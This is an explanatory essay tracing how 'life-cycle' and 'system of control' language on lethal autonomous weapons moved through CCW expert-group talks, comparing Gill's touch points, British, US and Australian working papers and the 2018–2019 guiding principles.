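# How life-cycle control language spread through autonomous weapons diplomacy

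## The Geneva talks, the law of attack and a weapon's life cycle

Lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) are, roughly, weapons that identify, select and engage targets without a human operator intervening in those tasks. Diplomats have discussed them in Geneva since 2014, and have argued for most of that time about how much human control such weapons need and when people have to exercise it. One answer is that people should control a weapon through decisions and checks across its whole life cycle, from the first study and design through testing, training and use to retirement, and not only when it fires. Australia proposed an early and detailed version of this idea in 2019, called a "system of control", and similar language has since appeared in principles, joint proposals, a political declaration and successive drafts of a possible agreement. Judging whether that language came from Australia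 or by other routes requires some background on how the Geneva talks work, what the law requires of an attacker and what "life cycle" ordinarily means.

### The convention and its consensus rule

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), adopted in October 1980 and in force since 1983. Its purpose is to ban or restrict weapons that cause combatants unnecessary suffering or strike civilians indiscriminately, according to *The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons*, a page by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA). The convention contains only general provisions, and separate protocols set out the bans and limits. These protocols cover fragments that X-rays cannot detect, mines and booby-traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and explosive remnants of war. A state can belong to the convention without accepting every protocol. UNODA's *High Contracting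 Parties and Signatories CCW* lists 128 parties to the convention in March 2025 and 99 to the protocol on explosive remnants.

The parties decide by consensus, which in CCW practice means that a text passes only if no state objects. This rule is hard to find in writing. In the United Nations' *Draft Rules of Procedure of the Third Review Conference* (2006), the rule on decisions refers to Article 8 of the convention without using the word "consensus". As Rosert (2021) explained in *Majorities, Not Consensus*, Article 8 has states adopt new protocols in the same way as they adopted the convention, which they did in 1980 without a vote because they could not agree on how to vote. UN lawyers advised in 1995 that this failure to decide bound nobody and that the parties could choose another procedure, but the parties have kept to consensus.

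Rosert granted that consensus brings reluctant states into the talks and that governments are more likely to comply with norms they have accepted. But it also gives each state a veto, and supporters of bans on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions had to negotiate their treaties elsewhere, in 1997 and 2008. She proposed a fallback vote by two-thirds of the parties, which today would mean 86 states. In August 2026 the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted 66 parties that had declared they were ready to negotiate on LAWS, so even her reform would have needed twenty more. Under consensus, a single refusal matters more than such counts. According to Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, Russia's refusal kept the word "negotiate" out of the November 2026 decision on future work.

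### The expert group and its mandates

Experts held informal meetings in 2014, 2015 and 2016. At their five-yearly review conference in December 2016, the parties created an open-ended Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on LAWS, a decision recorded in the United Nations' *Final Document of the Fifth Review Conference* (2016). *The group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems*, by Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin, explains that "open-ended" means the group is open to all parties, observer states, international organisations and non-governmental groups.

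The parties set the group's work through a mandate, which they have rewritten several times. At first they asked it to explore and agree on possible recommendations. Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin say this wording was deliberately broad because states still disagreed about what the problem was. For 2020 and 2021, the group's task was to clarify and develop a "normative and operational framework", meaning the rules and practices that apply to LAWS. From December 2021, its task was to consider proposals and elaborate possible measures, taking into account the CCW's existing protocols as one example.

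The mandate of November 2023, reprinted in the United Nations' *Final report* (2025), went furthest. Its goal was "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". An instrument can be a treaty or something much weaker, so states that wanted a treaty and states that opposed one could work on the same text. The Dutch disarmament mission, whose ambassador Robert in den Bosch chaired the group from 2024, called the phrase a "carefully crafted formula" in the Government of the Netherlands' *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*.

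In 2018, a sentence about the life cycle was a principle to guide further talks. By 2024, a similar sentence might be included in an agreement between states, so delegations had more reason to argue over each verb.

### What each kind of document is worth

A working paper gives the position of the governments that submit it and doesn't require anyone else's agreement. The United Nations' *Report of the 2022 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2022) lists ten working papers. Australia, Canada, Japan, South Korea, the UK and the US proposed principles and good practices in one, and eleven states offered a complete draft protocol in another. The group discussed the proposals but adopted none.

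A chair's draft is one diplomat's attempt to find words that everyone might accept. In den Bosch's "rolling text" went through many versions, and delegations could reopen any line. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), dated 18 December 2025, opens with the reservation that "nothing has reached consensus until everything has reached consensus". Square brackets enclose wording that is still open, including the first words of the draft's definition of LAWS. A chair's summary has even less standing. When delegations could not agree on conclusions in 2021, the chair's own account of the discussion went into an annex, according to the timeline in Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*.

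A consensus report is different because every participating party has let it pass. Governments cannot easily disown its wording afterwards, and lawyers may cite it as evidence of how states understand their existing duties. But it creates no new law. In September 2026, according to a United Nations transcript, Türkiye said it understood the references to control and human judgement in that month's report to set no legal standard beyond existing law. The parties can later endorse all or part of a report, as they did with the guiding principles on LAWS in November 2019, but their endorsement adds only authority, not legal force.

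Governments can also make a political declaration, a public promise that is not legally binding. It does not need the agreement of the CCW's parties, so a sponsor can draft it with a few partners and invite others to join. The United States led a 2023 declaration on military AI and autonomy outside the CCW.

Only a treaty would legally bind states, and only those that consent to it. States would have to adopt a new CCW protocol by consensus, and it would enter into force six months after twenty of them had notified their consent.

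What a document requires of states depends on both its legal status and its verbs. A working paper creates no obligations even if it says "shall", and a protocol in force can require very little if its verbs are "encourage" and "consider". When a non-binding text restates an existing legal duty, that duty still binds states under the older law.

### The law that applies to an attack

The expert group agreed as early as 2017 that international humanitarian law (IHL), which governs conduct in armed conflict, applies fully to LAWS. Four IHL rules come up constantly in the talks.

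Under the rule of distinction, attackers may target only combatants, military objectives, and civilians who are taking a direct part in the fighting. Proportionality forbids an attack on a lawful target if the attacker expects incidental harm to civilians that would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. Under the rule on precautions, those who plan and decide on attacks must do what is feasible to verify the target, to choose means that spare civilians, and to call off the attack if it turns out to be unlawful. The law also bans inherently indiscriminate weapons, which attackers cannot direct at a specific military target or whose effects they cannot limit as the law requires.

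The CCW's amended protocol on mines, which appears in the International Committee of the Red Cross' *Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Certain Conventional Weapons* (2005), already contains treaty language on indiscriminate use, excessive civilian harm and feasible precautions.

Long before a war, engineers and lawyers can check whether a weapon is inherently indiscriminate. It is harder to judge in advance whether an attack will be proportionate, because that depends on who is near the target and what destroying it would gain at the time.

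The main legal check before use is the legal review. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires its parties to determine, in the "study, development, acquisition or adoption" of a new weapon, whether its use would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. Some states, including the US, are not parties. The US signed the treaty but never ratified it, and conducts reviews under its own military policy. Lawyers dispute whether customary law requires all states to conduct them. Of the six states behind the 2022 paper, only the US is not a party, so the six cannot simply cite Article 36 as a shared duty. In 2016 the CCW's parties, including the US, came close to Article 36's wording when they recalled an "obligation" to make this determination. In the same document they promised to "urge and support" states that did not yet conduct reviews.

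In the 2019 talks, Austria objected that each state conducts weapons reviews at its own discretion, so the reviews do not create an international standard. The International Panel on the Regulation of Autonomous Weapons, a group of scientists, doubted that reviewers could properly examine functions that depend on machine learning.

### One weapon from first study to retirement

Suppose an army wants a loitering munition, a small armed drone that circles over an area until it finds a target and then dives into it. The drone would hunt mobile air-defence radars without an operator confirming the target.

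In the study stage, planners at the defence ministry decide what the weapon is for. "Air-defence radars" is a far narrower brief than "military vehicles", and the choice affects every later stage. In design, engineers at the manufacturer choose the sensors, set the maximum flight time and decide whether a radio link will let an operator abort. During development, programmers collect radar signals and images, train the recognition software on them and decide which civilian equipment it must ignore.

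Test officers then measure how often the drone mistakes a civilian weather radar for a military one in rain, under jamming and in unfamiliar terrain. A senior official decides what error rate is tolerable. Before acquisition, government lawyers complete the legal review, perhaps on condition that nobody uses the weapon near airports. A procurement chief or minister signs the contract. Instructors train commanders and operators, especially in what the drone fails to recognise.

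At the deployment stage, a senior commander sends the drones to a theatre and approves the rules for using them. For a particular attack, another commander sets a search area of, say, four kilometres by four, limits the flight to thirty minutes, judges the likely harm to civilians and orders the launch. An operator launches the drone and watches it for as long as the link holds, but the software chooses which radar to attack.

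Afterwards, investigators compare the drone's log with what it hit. If the drone struck a weather station, engineers may modify the target library, and the lawyers then have to decide whether the altered drone is in effect a new weapon that needs a new review. Years later, officials retire the type and decide whether to destroy or sell the stock.

The weather radar was a problem for almost everyone in this chain. Engineers could make the mistake rarer, testers could measure it and lawyers could restrict where the weapon was used, but it was up to the commander who ordered the launch to find out what was inside the search area. Diplomatic texts rarely name all these stages or people. A text may apply responsibility to the whole life cycle, testing to a few stages and human judgement to the use stage alone, so anyone comparing texts has to check which stages each of these covers.

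### When shared words show borrowing

"Life cycle" was a common term long before diplomats applied it to LAWS. Engineers and procurement officials use it for everything that happens to a system from the first idea to disposal, and the systems-engineering standard ISO/IEC 15288 has had "system life cycle processes" in its title since 2002. Other UN work on weapons uses a similar term. UNODA's *Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* page lists a briefing on a global framework for "through-life" management of ammunition. Article 36 has provided for legal review at several stages since 1977. Two delegations that each consulted their own procurement staff and lawyers could easily bring the same phrase to Geneva, so its presence in two texts does not by itself show that one borrowed from the other.

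Four tests help to tell borrowing from a separate origin, and the simplest is date. A text cannot borrow from a paper that did not yet exist, although its drafters may have heard the paper's ideas in earlier meetings. The date on a UN document can also mislead. The expert group's 2018 report is dated 23 October, but the group's last session that year ended on 31 August. The version of the rolling text matters too. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* lists versions of 26 November 2024 and 12 May 2025, and the December 2025 version followed.

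Distinctive wording is better evidence of borrowing than a shared topic. The phrase "system of control" would be a stronger clue than "life cycle", and an unusual list of stages repeated in the same order would be even stronger.

Australia co-wrote the joint papers of 2022 and 2023, so it had the opportunity to bring its own ideas into them. Its partners had the same opportunity, and the US had submitted a paper on human-machine interaction (the expert group's broad term for the ways people shape, direct or supervise a weapon) almost seven months before Australia's paper of March 2019.

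A footnote or statement naming the source would come closest to settling whether a later text borrowed from Australia's paper, but negotiated texts seldom include one. According to the transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, In den Bosch described the first rolling text as "a synthesis of proposals and positions brought forward by States", which credits no particular country. If a later text shares only common vocabulary with Australia's paper, and neither authorship nor attribution connects the two, a separate origin is at least as likely as borrowing.

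| Date | Text | Kind of document |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 28 August 2018 | US paper on human-machine interaction | National working paper |
| August 2018 | Ten "possible" guiding principles | Part of a consensus report |
| 20 March 2019 | Australia's paper on its system of control | National working paper |
| August 2019, endorsed November 2019 | Eleven guiding principles | Part of a consensus report, endorsed by the CCW's parties |
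| 2022 | Principles and good practices of the six states | Joint working paper |
| March 2023 | Draft articles of the six states | Joint working paper |
| 2023 | US-led Political Declaration | Political declaration outside the CCW |
| 26 November 2024, 12 May 2025, 18 December 2025 | Rolling text | Chair's drafts |
| 4 September 2026 | Expert group's final report | Consensus report |

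## Control exercised in stages: national papers of 2018 and 2019

By the time Australia presented its system of control in Geneva in March 2019, delegations had been dividing human control into stages for about a year. The approach appealed to them partly because it postponed an argument over wording. Some governments wanted a commitment to "meaningful human control", others preferred "judgement" or "supervision", and no term had everyone's support. Governments that disagreed about the term could still list the points at which people make decisions about a weapon.

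### The chair's "sunrise slide"

Amandeep Singh Gill, the Indian ambassador who chaired the expert group in 2018, gave other delegations a list they could work from. He prepared three slides for the discussion of the human element on 11 and 12 April. The first, known as the "sunrise slide", showed four areas of "touch points" where people can shape what a weapon does. The UN Group of Governmental Experts' *Chair's summary of the discussion* (2018) lists them as research and development; testing, evaluation and reviews; deployment, command and control; and use and abort. Gill also arranged the competing terms in columns of four verbs, such as "maintaining", six qualifiers, such as "meaningful", and eight nouns, including "control", "judgment" and "supervision". These can be combined into 192 phrases, though Gill didn't present the list as complete.

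Delegates listed concrete tasks for each of the four areas. In research and development, programmers write the algorithms, specialists train the software, and engineers have to build in a way for an operator to intervene later. In testing and review, states have to show that their forces can use the weapon in accordance with IHL. During deployment, people set and adjust the mission, decide when and where to use lethal force, and keep at least intermittent contact with the weapon. In use, operators need to know the weapon well enough to judge whether it suits its surroundings, and they need a way to override it, either at every step of targeting or at least while it selects and engages a target.

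These were the views of unnamed delegations, set side by side in a chair's summary, and nobody had agreed to them as a package. The slide also left open whether strong control at one stage could make up for weak control at another. A solid line on it indicated that national rules could cover all four areas, but that international or industry regulation might not.

By the end of August the four touch points had become six. The UN Group of Governmental Experts' *Report of the 2018 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2018) added political direction before development begins and assessment after use, both of which delegations had suggested in April. The group said accountability linked all six. It was more cautious about the moment of use. People had to retain responsibility for the use of force, and this "could extend to" intervening in a weapon's operation as far as possible or feasible.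 The group also affirmed, as a possible guiding principle, that human responsibility should be considered across a weapon's entire life cycle.

### British and American versions

The UK submitted *Human Machine Touchpoints*, with a subtitle about "human control over weapon development and targeting cycles", to the August 2018 session. UNODA lists the paper as CCW/GGE.2/2018/WP.1 and mistakenly dates it 8 April 2018. The same list gives that date to papers from both of that year's sessions, including a US paper with 28 August printed on its first page. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2018 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* places the British paper in August.

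The British title combines Gill's touchpoints with the contested phrase "human control" and applies them to two cycles, which differs slightly from a single line of phases. A weapon goes through development once, or a few times if engineers modify it, while commanders go through a targeting cycle (choosing a target, choosing the means, attacking and assessing the result) for every attack. A model with both cycles can include decisions that people must make again for each attack.

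In 2024 the United Kingdom still held that human judgement "will always be necessary throughout the development and use" of autonomous weapons. Another British paper, on the human role in autonomous warfare, concerned Article 36, a campaign group named after the treaty provision on legal review. In its *Letter to the UK government*, the group worried that the UK's idea of control might rely too heavily on early research and development.

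In *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (CCW/GGE.2/2018/WP.4, 28 August 2018), the United States took its list of stages from Gill. It quoted his four touch points, thanked him for framing them and cited his summary in a footnote. It recommended considering all the touch points together, because a problem found at one may be solved at another. For example, a research laboratory might solve a difficulty that soldiers meet in use, and new rules of engagement (a military's orders on when its personnel may use force) might deal with a flaw found in development.

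Most of the measures in the US paper were older than Gill's slide. The Defense Department's Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012, already set requirements at different stages of a weapon's design, development and deployment. Developers must test a weapon under realistic conditions, including what an adversary might do to it. Officials must certify that operators have the right training. The controls must be understandable to a trained operator and include clear procedures for switching functions on and off. If a weapon uses autonomy in a new way, senior officials review it before formal development and again before the military fields it.

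One of the directive's rules requires designers to make the weapon finish its attack within the time the commander intended or, if it cannot, stop or request further input from an operator. Designers can thus protect a decision that the commander makes later. If the two sides agree a ceasefire after a commander authorises an attack on a lawful target but before the weapon strikes, the US counts the strike as a possible "unintended engagement", which the rule is meant to prevent.

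The American officials wanted people to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and rejected "human control" as the central idea. They argued that an operator who reflexively presses a button to approve each strike a machine recommends may control every aspect of the weapon while exercising hardly any judgement. Automation can also give an operator more time to understand the situation. The button example is a fair warning against treating physical control as enough, though a supporter of *meaningful* control could reply that reflexive approval isn't meaningful either.

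The US position on the moment of use was that commanders must make the legal judgements IHL requires, including on distinction and proportionality, but that nobody has to control the weapon manually throughout. The paper cites anti-radiation missiles and artillery shells already in service that sense programmed types of target and guide themselves. Less human involvement may be more appropriate in defence against incoming missiles, because a machine reacts faster and more accurately than a gunner.

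The US also opposed codifying best practices or setting new international standards, arguing that technology would soon make them obsolete. Four years later it co-sponsored a paper with "good practices" in its title, so either the objection had softened or it had applied only to something more formal.

France submitted a paper to the same session under almost the same title as the American one. The group's agenda could explain the similarity, since it already had an item on "human-machine interaction in the development, deployment and use" of these technologies.

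### Australia's nine stages

Australia's first contribution, *The Australian Article 36 Review Process* (CCW/GGE.2/2018/WP.6), was narrower. In it, Australia explained how it conducts legal reviews and committed itself to reviewing all new means and methods of warfare. It also considered a sweeping ban on autonomous weapons premature. Devitt and Copeland (2021), in *Australia's Approach to AI Governance in Security & Defence*, date the paper to 30 August 2018, the day before the session ended.

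According to Devitt and Copeland, reviewers compare a weapon's normal or expected use with the rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions, which includes ensuring that operators understand its functions and limits. The duty in Article 36 concerns new weapons, however, not each later attack. Legal review, the subject of the 2018 paper, was one part of what Australia would later call its system of control.

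In a November 2018 statement published by its Geneva mission as *CCW Meeting of High Contracting Parties*, Australia thanked Gill for his work as chair and asked for an open discussion in 2019 of the benefits and challenges of autonomy in weapons. Its contribution to that discussion was *Australia's System of Control and Applications for Autonomous Weapon Systems*, CCW/GGE.1/2019/WP.2, dated 20 March 2019. A revised version, WP.2/Rev.1, followed on 26 March, the second day of the session.

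Devitt and Copeland list the paper's nine stages. Applied to a drone that hunts air-defence radars, they would work roughly like this:

1. **Legal and policy framework.** The government decides what kinds of weapon its forces should acquire and for what purposes, and whether a radar-hunting drone is among them.
2. **Design and development.** Engineers build in limits, such as a maximum flight time.
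3. **Testing, evaluation and review.** Testers measure how often the drone mistakes other equipment for a military radar, and lawyers use their results in the legal review.
4. **Acceptance, training and certification.** The military takes the drone into service and certifies the people who will operate it.
5. **Pre-deployment selection.** Planners choose the forces and weapons that suit a particular operation.
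6. **Weapon use parameters.** Commanders set limits on where, when and against what the drone may operate.
7. **Pre-deployment certification and training.** The unit that is about to leave prepares for this operation and its conditions.
8. **Strategic and military controls for the use of force.** Rules of engagement and targeting directives govern the attacks themselves.
9. **After-action evaluation.** Investigators study what happened and pass the lessons back to the earlier stages.

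Australia's list begins and ends in much the same places as the expert group's six touch points of August 2018, and adds most of its detail in between. The expert group had two touch points between testing and the assessment after use, while Australia had five stages, mostly for preparing people and setting limits before a mission. None of Australia's nine stages is called "use" or "abort", and none covers retirement. The Australian Department of Defence's *Policy Settings for Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2026) has since extended the country's policies to cover research and design through to decommissioning, and applies to all military AI as well as weapons.

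Australia's central claim was that these controls accumulate. Digital Watch's *UN GGE on LAWS* (2019) records that, on the first morning of the March session, Australia described a system that "incrementally builds upon itself" by embedding controls in military processes at every stage from design to use. Devitt and Copeland divide the controls into legal, policy, technical and professional ones. If engineers limit the drone's flight to thirty minutes and lawyers approve it only for areas without civilian radars, the commander who launches it has fewer mistakes left to prevent.

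Sanders (2024), in *Bridging the Legal Gap Between Principles and Standards in Military AI*, explained the idea with a soldier's rifle. By the time the soldier fires, the government has decided to buy that model, testers have confirmed that it performs as expected, and lawyers have checked that its performance is lawful. The soldier has learned to use it and has orders on when to fire. Pulling the trigger is the last of many controlled decisions. Sanders, a former legal officer in the Australian Army, described the controls as "structured and nested".

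The comparison is persuasive about the number of people involved but weaker as a guide to autonomous weapons, because the soldier with the rifle still sees the target and decides whether to shoot. Sanders acknowledged that the model allows removing that last step. On her reading, "direct human control is not necessarily required" when a weapon takes effect. With suitable design choices and limits on deployment, a fully autonomous weapon could lawfully carry out lethal strikes without human intervention after the decision to deploy it.

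Proportionality is the difficult case because the military value of a strike and the likely harm to civilians both change with time and place. Sanders thought that programmers or commanders could address this in advance by blocking strikes in situations where nobody can adequately assess those factors. This would require people at earlier stages to recognise which judgements they cannot make. Whether decisions made so early amount to control over an attack remains contested.

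For controls to accumulate, limits set at one stage have to reach the people at the next. A legal reviewer might approve the drone on condition that nobody uses it near weather stations, but that condition has no effect unless it is included in the rules of engagement and the operators' training. Sanders called for Australia to specify how earlier limits are enforced later, what standard a machine must meet, and which legal judgements people can't hand over at all. In her view, the nine stages largely reframe how modern militaries already buy and use weapons. This makes the model easy to follow, but a government could also adopt it superficially and change nothing to deal with autonomy.

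Australia also used the model to argue in 2019 that states don't need a specific ban "at this time" if they uphold their existing obligations. A 2020 Australian Defence Force document that Devitt and Copeland quote describes both Geneva papers as an attempt to show that existing IHL "is sufficient to regulate current and envisaged weapon systems". An Australian Senate committee had been less confident in existing law in 2015, when it recommended that the government support international efforts to create a regulatory regime for autonomous weapons. The model's nine stages show where a responsible government can intervene, but not that its interventions will be good enough or that other governments will make them.

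### The four models compared

| Model | Stages named | What people exercise | Is control at the moment of use necessary? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gill's slide, April 2018 (informal, no symbol) | Four: research and development; testing and reviews; deployment and command; use and abort | Left open: control, supervision, oversight or judgement | Delegations called for human decisions on when and where to use force, and for a means of intervening |
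| UK paper, CCW/GGE.2/2018/WP.1, August 2018 | Two cycles: weapon development and targeting | Human control | By 2024 the United Kingdom held that human judgement is always necessary in use |
| US paper, CCW/GGE.2/2018/WP.4, 28 August 2018 | Gill's four touch points, combined with the requirements of the 2012 directive | Judgement, supported by testing, training and review | Manual control is not; the commander's legal judgement is |
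| Australian paper, CCW/GGE.1/2019/WP.2, 20 March 2019 (revised 26 March) | Nine, from legal and policy framework to after-action evaluation | Control, in legal, policy, technical and professional forms | Not always, as Sanders reads it |

Close allies disagreed over whether to use the term "human control". Within the same month, the UK put it in a paper's title and the US called a focus on it misplaced. Australia, like the UK, used the word "control", but meant something close to what the US described, a series of checks that lets commanders rely on a weapon without operating it by hand. A later text could therefore combine stages from all three countries without resolving what people must do at each.

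### Who stated the idea first

Others raised the idea in Geneva before Australia did. In March 2018 the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2018), as the coalition Stop Killer Robots was then known, urged states to identify the "touchpoints" through which people could exercise the necessary control. The coalition put the word in quotation marks, so it may have picked it up from someone else. At the April session, according to Gill's summary, some delegations approached control through "the different phases of the lifecycle of a weapon system" and asked how much control people could apply at each. This was life-cycle control in all but name, eleven months before Australia's 2019 paper. In August 2018 the US recommended that states deal with autonomy in their processes for managing a weapon's life cycle, two days before Australia's paper on legal review.

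Australia may have been one of the delegations that spoke this way in April, since it took part in the session's general exchange of views and the summary gives no names. But its August paper is some evidence against an early Australian lead. Australia wrote about legal review in it, although a session devoted partly to touch points would have been a natural place to present a nine-stage model if the government already had one ready.

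The 2019 paper looks more like an answer to a question the group had already asked. In its August 2018 report, the group called for more discussion of human-machine interaction in the various phases of a weapon's life cycle. One of the guiding questions on the first morning of the March 2019 session was how people exercise involvement in the use of force with existing weapons "over different stages of their life cycle". Australia described its own system in the same discussion. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2019 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* lists the paper among those for March, and the 2018 documents include no national paper on a "system of control".

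Australia didn't have to take the structure from Gill, however. Its defence department already divides the acquisition of equipment into phases, from strategy and concepts to service and disposal, with government decisions between them. The US directive of 2012 followed a similar sequence for similar reasons. The Netherlands also placed control before an attack, but in a different way. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) describe a Dutch "wider loop" approach, which they criticise as too permissive, in which commanders exercise meaningful human control when they plan an attack. This approach covered only planning, not a weapon's whole life.

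The evidence is consistent with Australia adopting an idea already in circulation and giving it what was probably its fullest national form up to that point. Australia added the name "system of control", the nine stages in their particular order and the claim that controls build on one another. All six governments behind the 2022 joint paper had spoken in the general exchange in April 2018, so each could have learned to think in stages from Gill's slide. Only a more distinctive phrase in one of their later texts, such as "weapon use parameters", would suggest Australian influence.

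## Responsibility and human-machine interaction: the guiding principles

The expert group wrote this talk of stages into its 2018 and 2019 reports, and no participating state blocked the text. Three of the eleven guiding principles apply across a weapon's life cycle: (b) on human responsibility, (c) on human-machine interaction and (g) on risk assessment. None of the three uses the word "control", although most delegations did in the debates.

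### Ten principles, then eleven

The UN Group of Governmental Experts agreed on ten "possible" guiding principles at the end of its August 2018 session. ICT4Peace (2018), a foundation that attended the talks, recorded that delegates overran by eight hours and finished at 1:10 a.m. on Saturday 1 September. In the group's 2018 report, principle (b) and the principle on risk assessment, then lettered (f), already have the exact wording that states endorsed in 2019.

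Australia's paper on its system of control came more than six months later, so it cannot be the source of either principle. Australian diplomats may have supported the wording in 2018, but more than eighty other parties also sent delegations, and the report does not attribute any clause to a particular delegation.

According to Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin, the group dropped the word "possible" in 2019 and inserted principle (c), moving the later principles down one letter. Acheson (2019), in *While a few countries control the CCW, we risk losing control*, reports that the final meeting ended at 3:08 a.m. on 22 August. The CCW's parties endorsed all eleven principles at their meeting that November, and the United Nations printed them as an annex to that meeting's final report.

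In the same 2019 report that adopted a principle on human-machine interaction, the group stopped using "human control" as a standalone phrase, as it had in earlier reports. The US insisted on the removal, which Brazil and other delegations criticised. At the August meeting Human Rights Watch (2019), the advocacy organisation that coordinated the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, objected to "the downplaying of human control", whose importance more than a dozen states had raised that day. The broader term "human-machine interaction" was probably as much as the US would accept.

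The wording of principle (c) suggests a source older than Australia's paper, although the group wrote (c) after that paper and could have drawn on it. The group's 2018 report refers to the "extent and quality of the human-machine interaction in the various phases" of a weapon's life cycle, and (c) has "quality and extent of human-machine interaction" and "various stages of the life cycle". According to Gill's 2018 summary, people could exert control, supervision, oversight or judgement "in varied forms and at different times", and under (c) interaction "may take various forms". The pairing of extent and quality is distinctive enough to suggest borrowing, and (c) does not use Australia's own terms, such as "system of control" and "weapon use parameters".

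The 2019 chair, Ljupčo Jivan Gjorgjinski of North Macedonia, described the drafting in his summary, an addendum to the United Nations' *Report of the 2019 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2019). He circulated draft conclusions before informal meetings in May and June, and in the June version he presented some as possible new principles. Principle (c) most likely came from the group's 2018 text through these drafts.

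### The wording of (b), (c) and (g)

| Principle | What runs across the life cycle | Stages covered | Operative words | First agreed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (b) | Human responsibility for decisions on use | The "entire life cycle", with no list | "should be considered" | 2018, as (b) |
| (c) | Human-machine interaction | "various stages", unnamed | "may … be implemented" | 2019 |
| (g) | Risk assessments and mitigation measures | Design, development, testing and deployment | "should be part of" | 2018, as (f) |

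Under principle (b), people "must" retain responsibility for decisions on the use of weapons, because accountability cannot pass to machines. The next sentence is weaker: "This should be considered across the entire life cycle of the weapons system." "Should" makes this a recommendation, and "considered" does not require any particular result. "This" also refers back to decisions on *use*, so the sentence creates no separate responsibility for design or testing. Engineers deciding whether to fit a radio link to the radar-hunting drone would follow the sentence if they considered whether a commander could still answer for a strike without the link, even if they then left it out.

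Some organisations read more into (b), or worried that others would. In March 2019 Human Rights Watch complained that the principles used "responsibility" in more than one sense, only one of them legal. That same week the International Committee of the Red Cross described the 2018 agreement as one on human "responsibility – or control". But a minister can be legally responsible for a weapon that nobody controls, in the sense of being able to steer it, recall it or otherwise affect what it does. The US insisted on deleting one of the two words, which it would have had little reason to do if they had meant the same thing.

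In Gjorgjinski's summary, delegations went further than principle (b), holding that people can *exercise* responsibility at various stages, not just consider it. But they disagreed on whether anyone had to supervise a weapon in real time. One view was that human judgement must come reasonably close in time to an attack to remain valid, which would limit how much states could decide in advance.

In principle (c), the life cycle appears only in an aside. Under the main clause, human-machine interaction "should ensure" that the use of these weapons complies with international law. The aside adds that interaction "may" happen at various stages, so states can spread it out but don't have to. A state could concentrate nearly all human involvement in the launch decision, or in design, and still satisfy (c) as long as the weapon's use was lawful. Interaction is also a broader concept than control.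 An operator who watches a drone's camera feed without an abort button is interacting with the drone but can't change what it hits.

The second sentence of (c) is more demanding. When states decide the extent and quality of interaction a weapon needs, they should consider factors including the operational context and the capabilities of the weapon as a whole. Richard Moyes's *Critical Commentary on the "Guiding Principles"* (2019), written for Article 36, inferred that at least some interaction should occur where people can take that context into account. It also noted that "operational context" might mean one specific operation or something as broad as use at sea. It judged the principle useful, but only as a placeholder for more substantial work.

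Principle (g) is the most concrete of the three. Under it, states should assess and reduce risks during four listed stages, not merely consider doing so. It doesn't mention use, review after use or retirement, and it sets no limit on acceptable risk. It also covers "any weapons systems", autonomous or not. Moyes saw this as a weakness in a text about autonomy, but he thought (g) might be the only principle to lead to something productive. He read it as states accepting a general commitment to assess risk, without tying it to a treaty, and thought their assessments could cover the cumulative harm from a type of weapon as well as the harm from single attacks.

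The group said more about risk in paragraph 23 of its 2019 report, under the heading of military applications. Gjorgjinski listed this paragraph among those with consensus wording, whereas paragraph 24 contained points that needed more work. In 2020 the US asked the group to build on the first two sub-paragraphs of paragraph 23 by cataloguing more risks and mitigation measures for the stages named in (g).

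Paragraph 23 of the 2018 report gives a different list of practices, based on the six touch points and firmer in places than the principles. Developers "must" bring other disciplines into research, for example through independent ethics reviews, and states "must" develop certification procedures for all likely or intended uses, but both duties apply only "where feasible and appropriate". States must also review an existing weapon if a modification significantly changes its use, and should pay for the training needed to keep people accountable throughout development and deployment.

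The group affirmed all the principles "without prejudice to the result of future discussions" and as a guide to its further work. Moyes stressed that this made them a starting point rather than a policy. France and Germany nonetheless presented the eleven principles, unchanged, as a political declaration through their Alliance for Multilateralism. Moyes thought this let them argue that they had kept an earlier promise to work for such a declaration.

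### Moyes's objection to spreading responsibility

Moyes thought the life-cycle sentence in (b) added little because it left out the distinction between accountability and responsibility. A commander can be accountable for a strike because of their place in the chain of command, but not reasonably responsible for it if the military has given the weapon too much freedom to act. If headquarters approves the drone to search a whole province for a day, the commander who launches it will have to answer for a strike on a weather station that they could not realistically have foreseen.

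He feared that militaries would gradually get used to this, and that accountability and responsibility could become so widely distributed that "neither really fall anywhere at all". He saw the British and Australian working papers as moves in this direction, because they absorbed the problem of autonomy into "a broad system of bureaucratic mechanisms" that the two governments claimed were effective. He thought none of these mechanisms answered the central questions. Article 36's later analysis, *Autonomous weapons*, identifies two such questions: which systems states should rule out entirely, and how people can keep meaningful control over the rest.

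According to Gill's summary, some delegations had already argued in 2018 that dividing control among several touch points does not dilute responsibility, because accountability runs through each of them. This shows who would face questions after a strike, but not whether anyone made an adequate judgement about that particular attack. Moyes was a little too harsh on Australia, whose model includes a stage for setting limits on a weapon's use. But the model sets no standard for how tight those limits must be, so his question about too much freedom remains open.

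### The 2020 commentaries

In 2020, as the pandemic disrupted meetings, the new chair, Ambassador Jānis Kārkliņš of Latvia, asked governments to explain in writing how they understood the principles and applied them at home. Laura Bruun, who reviewed the year's talks for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, counted 23 commentaries and working papers from 26 states parties, the Non-Aligned Movement (a large bloc of mostly developing countries) and civil society groups. Reaching Critical Will lists Australia, the UK and the US among the contributors.

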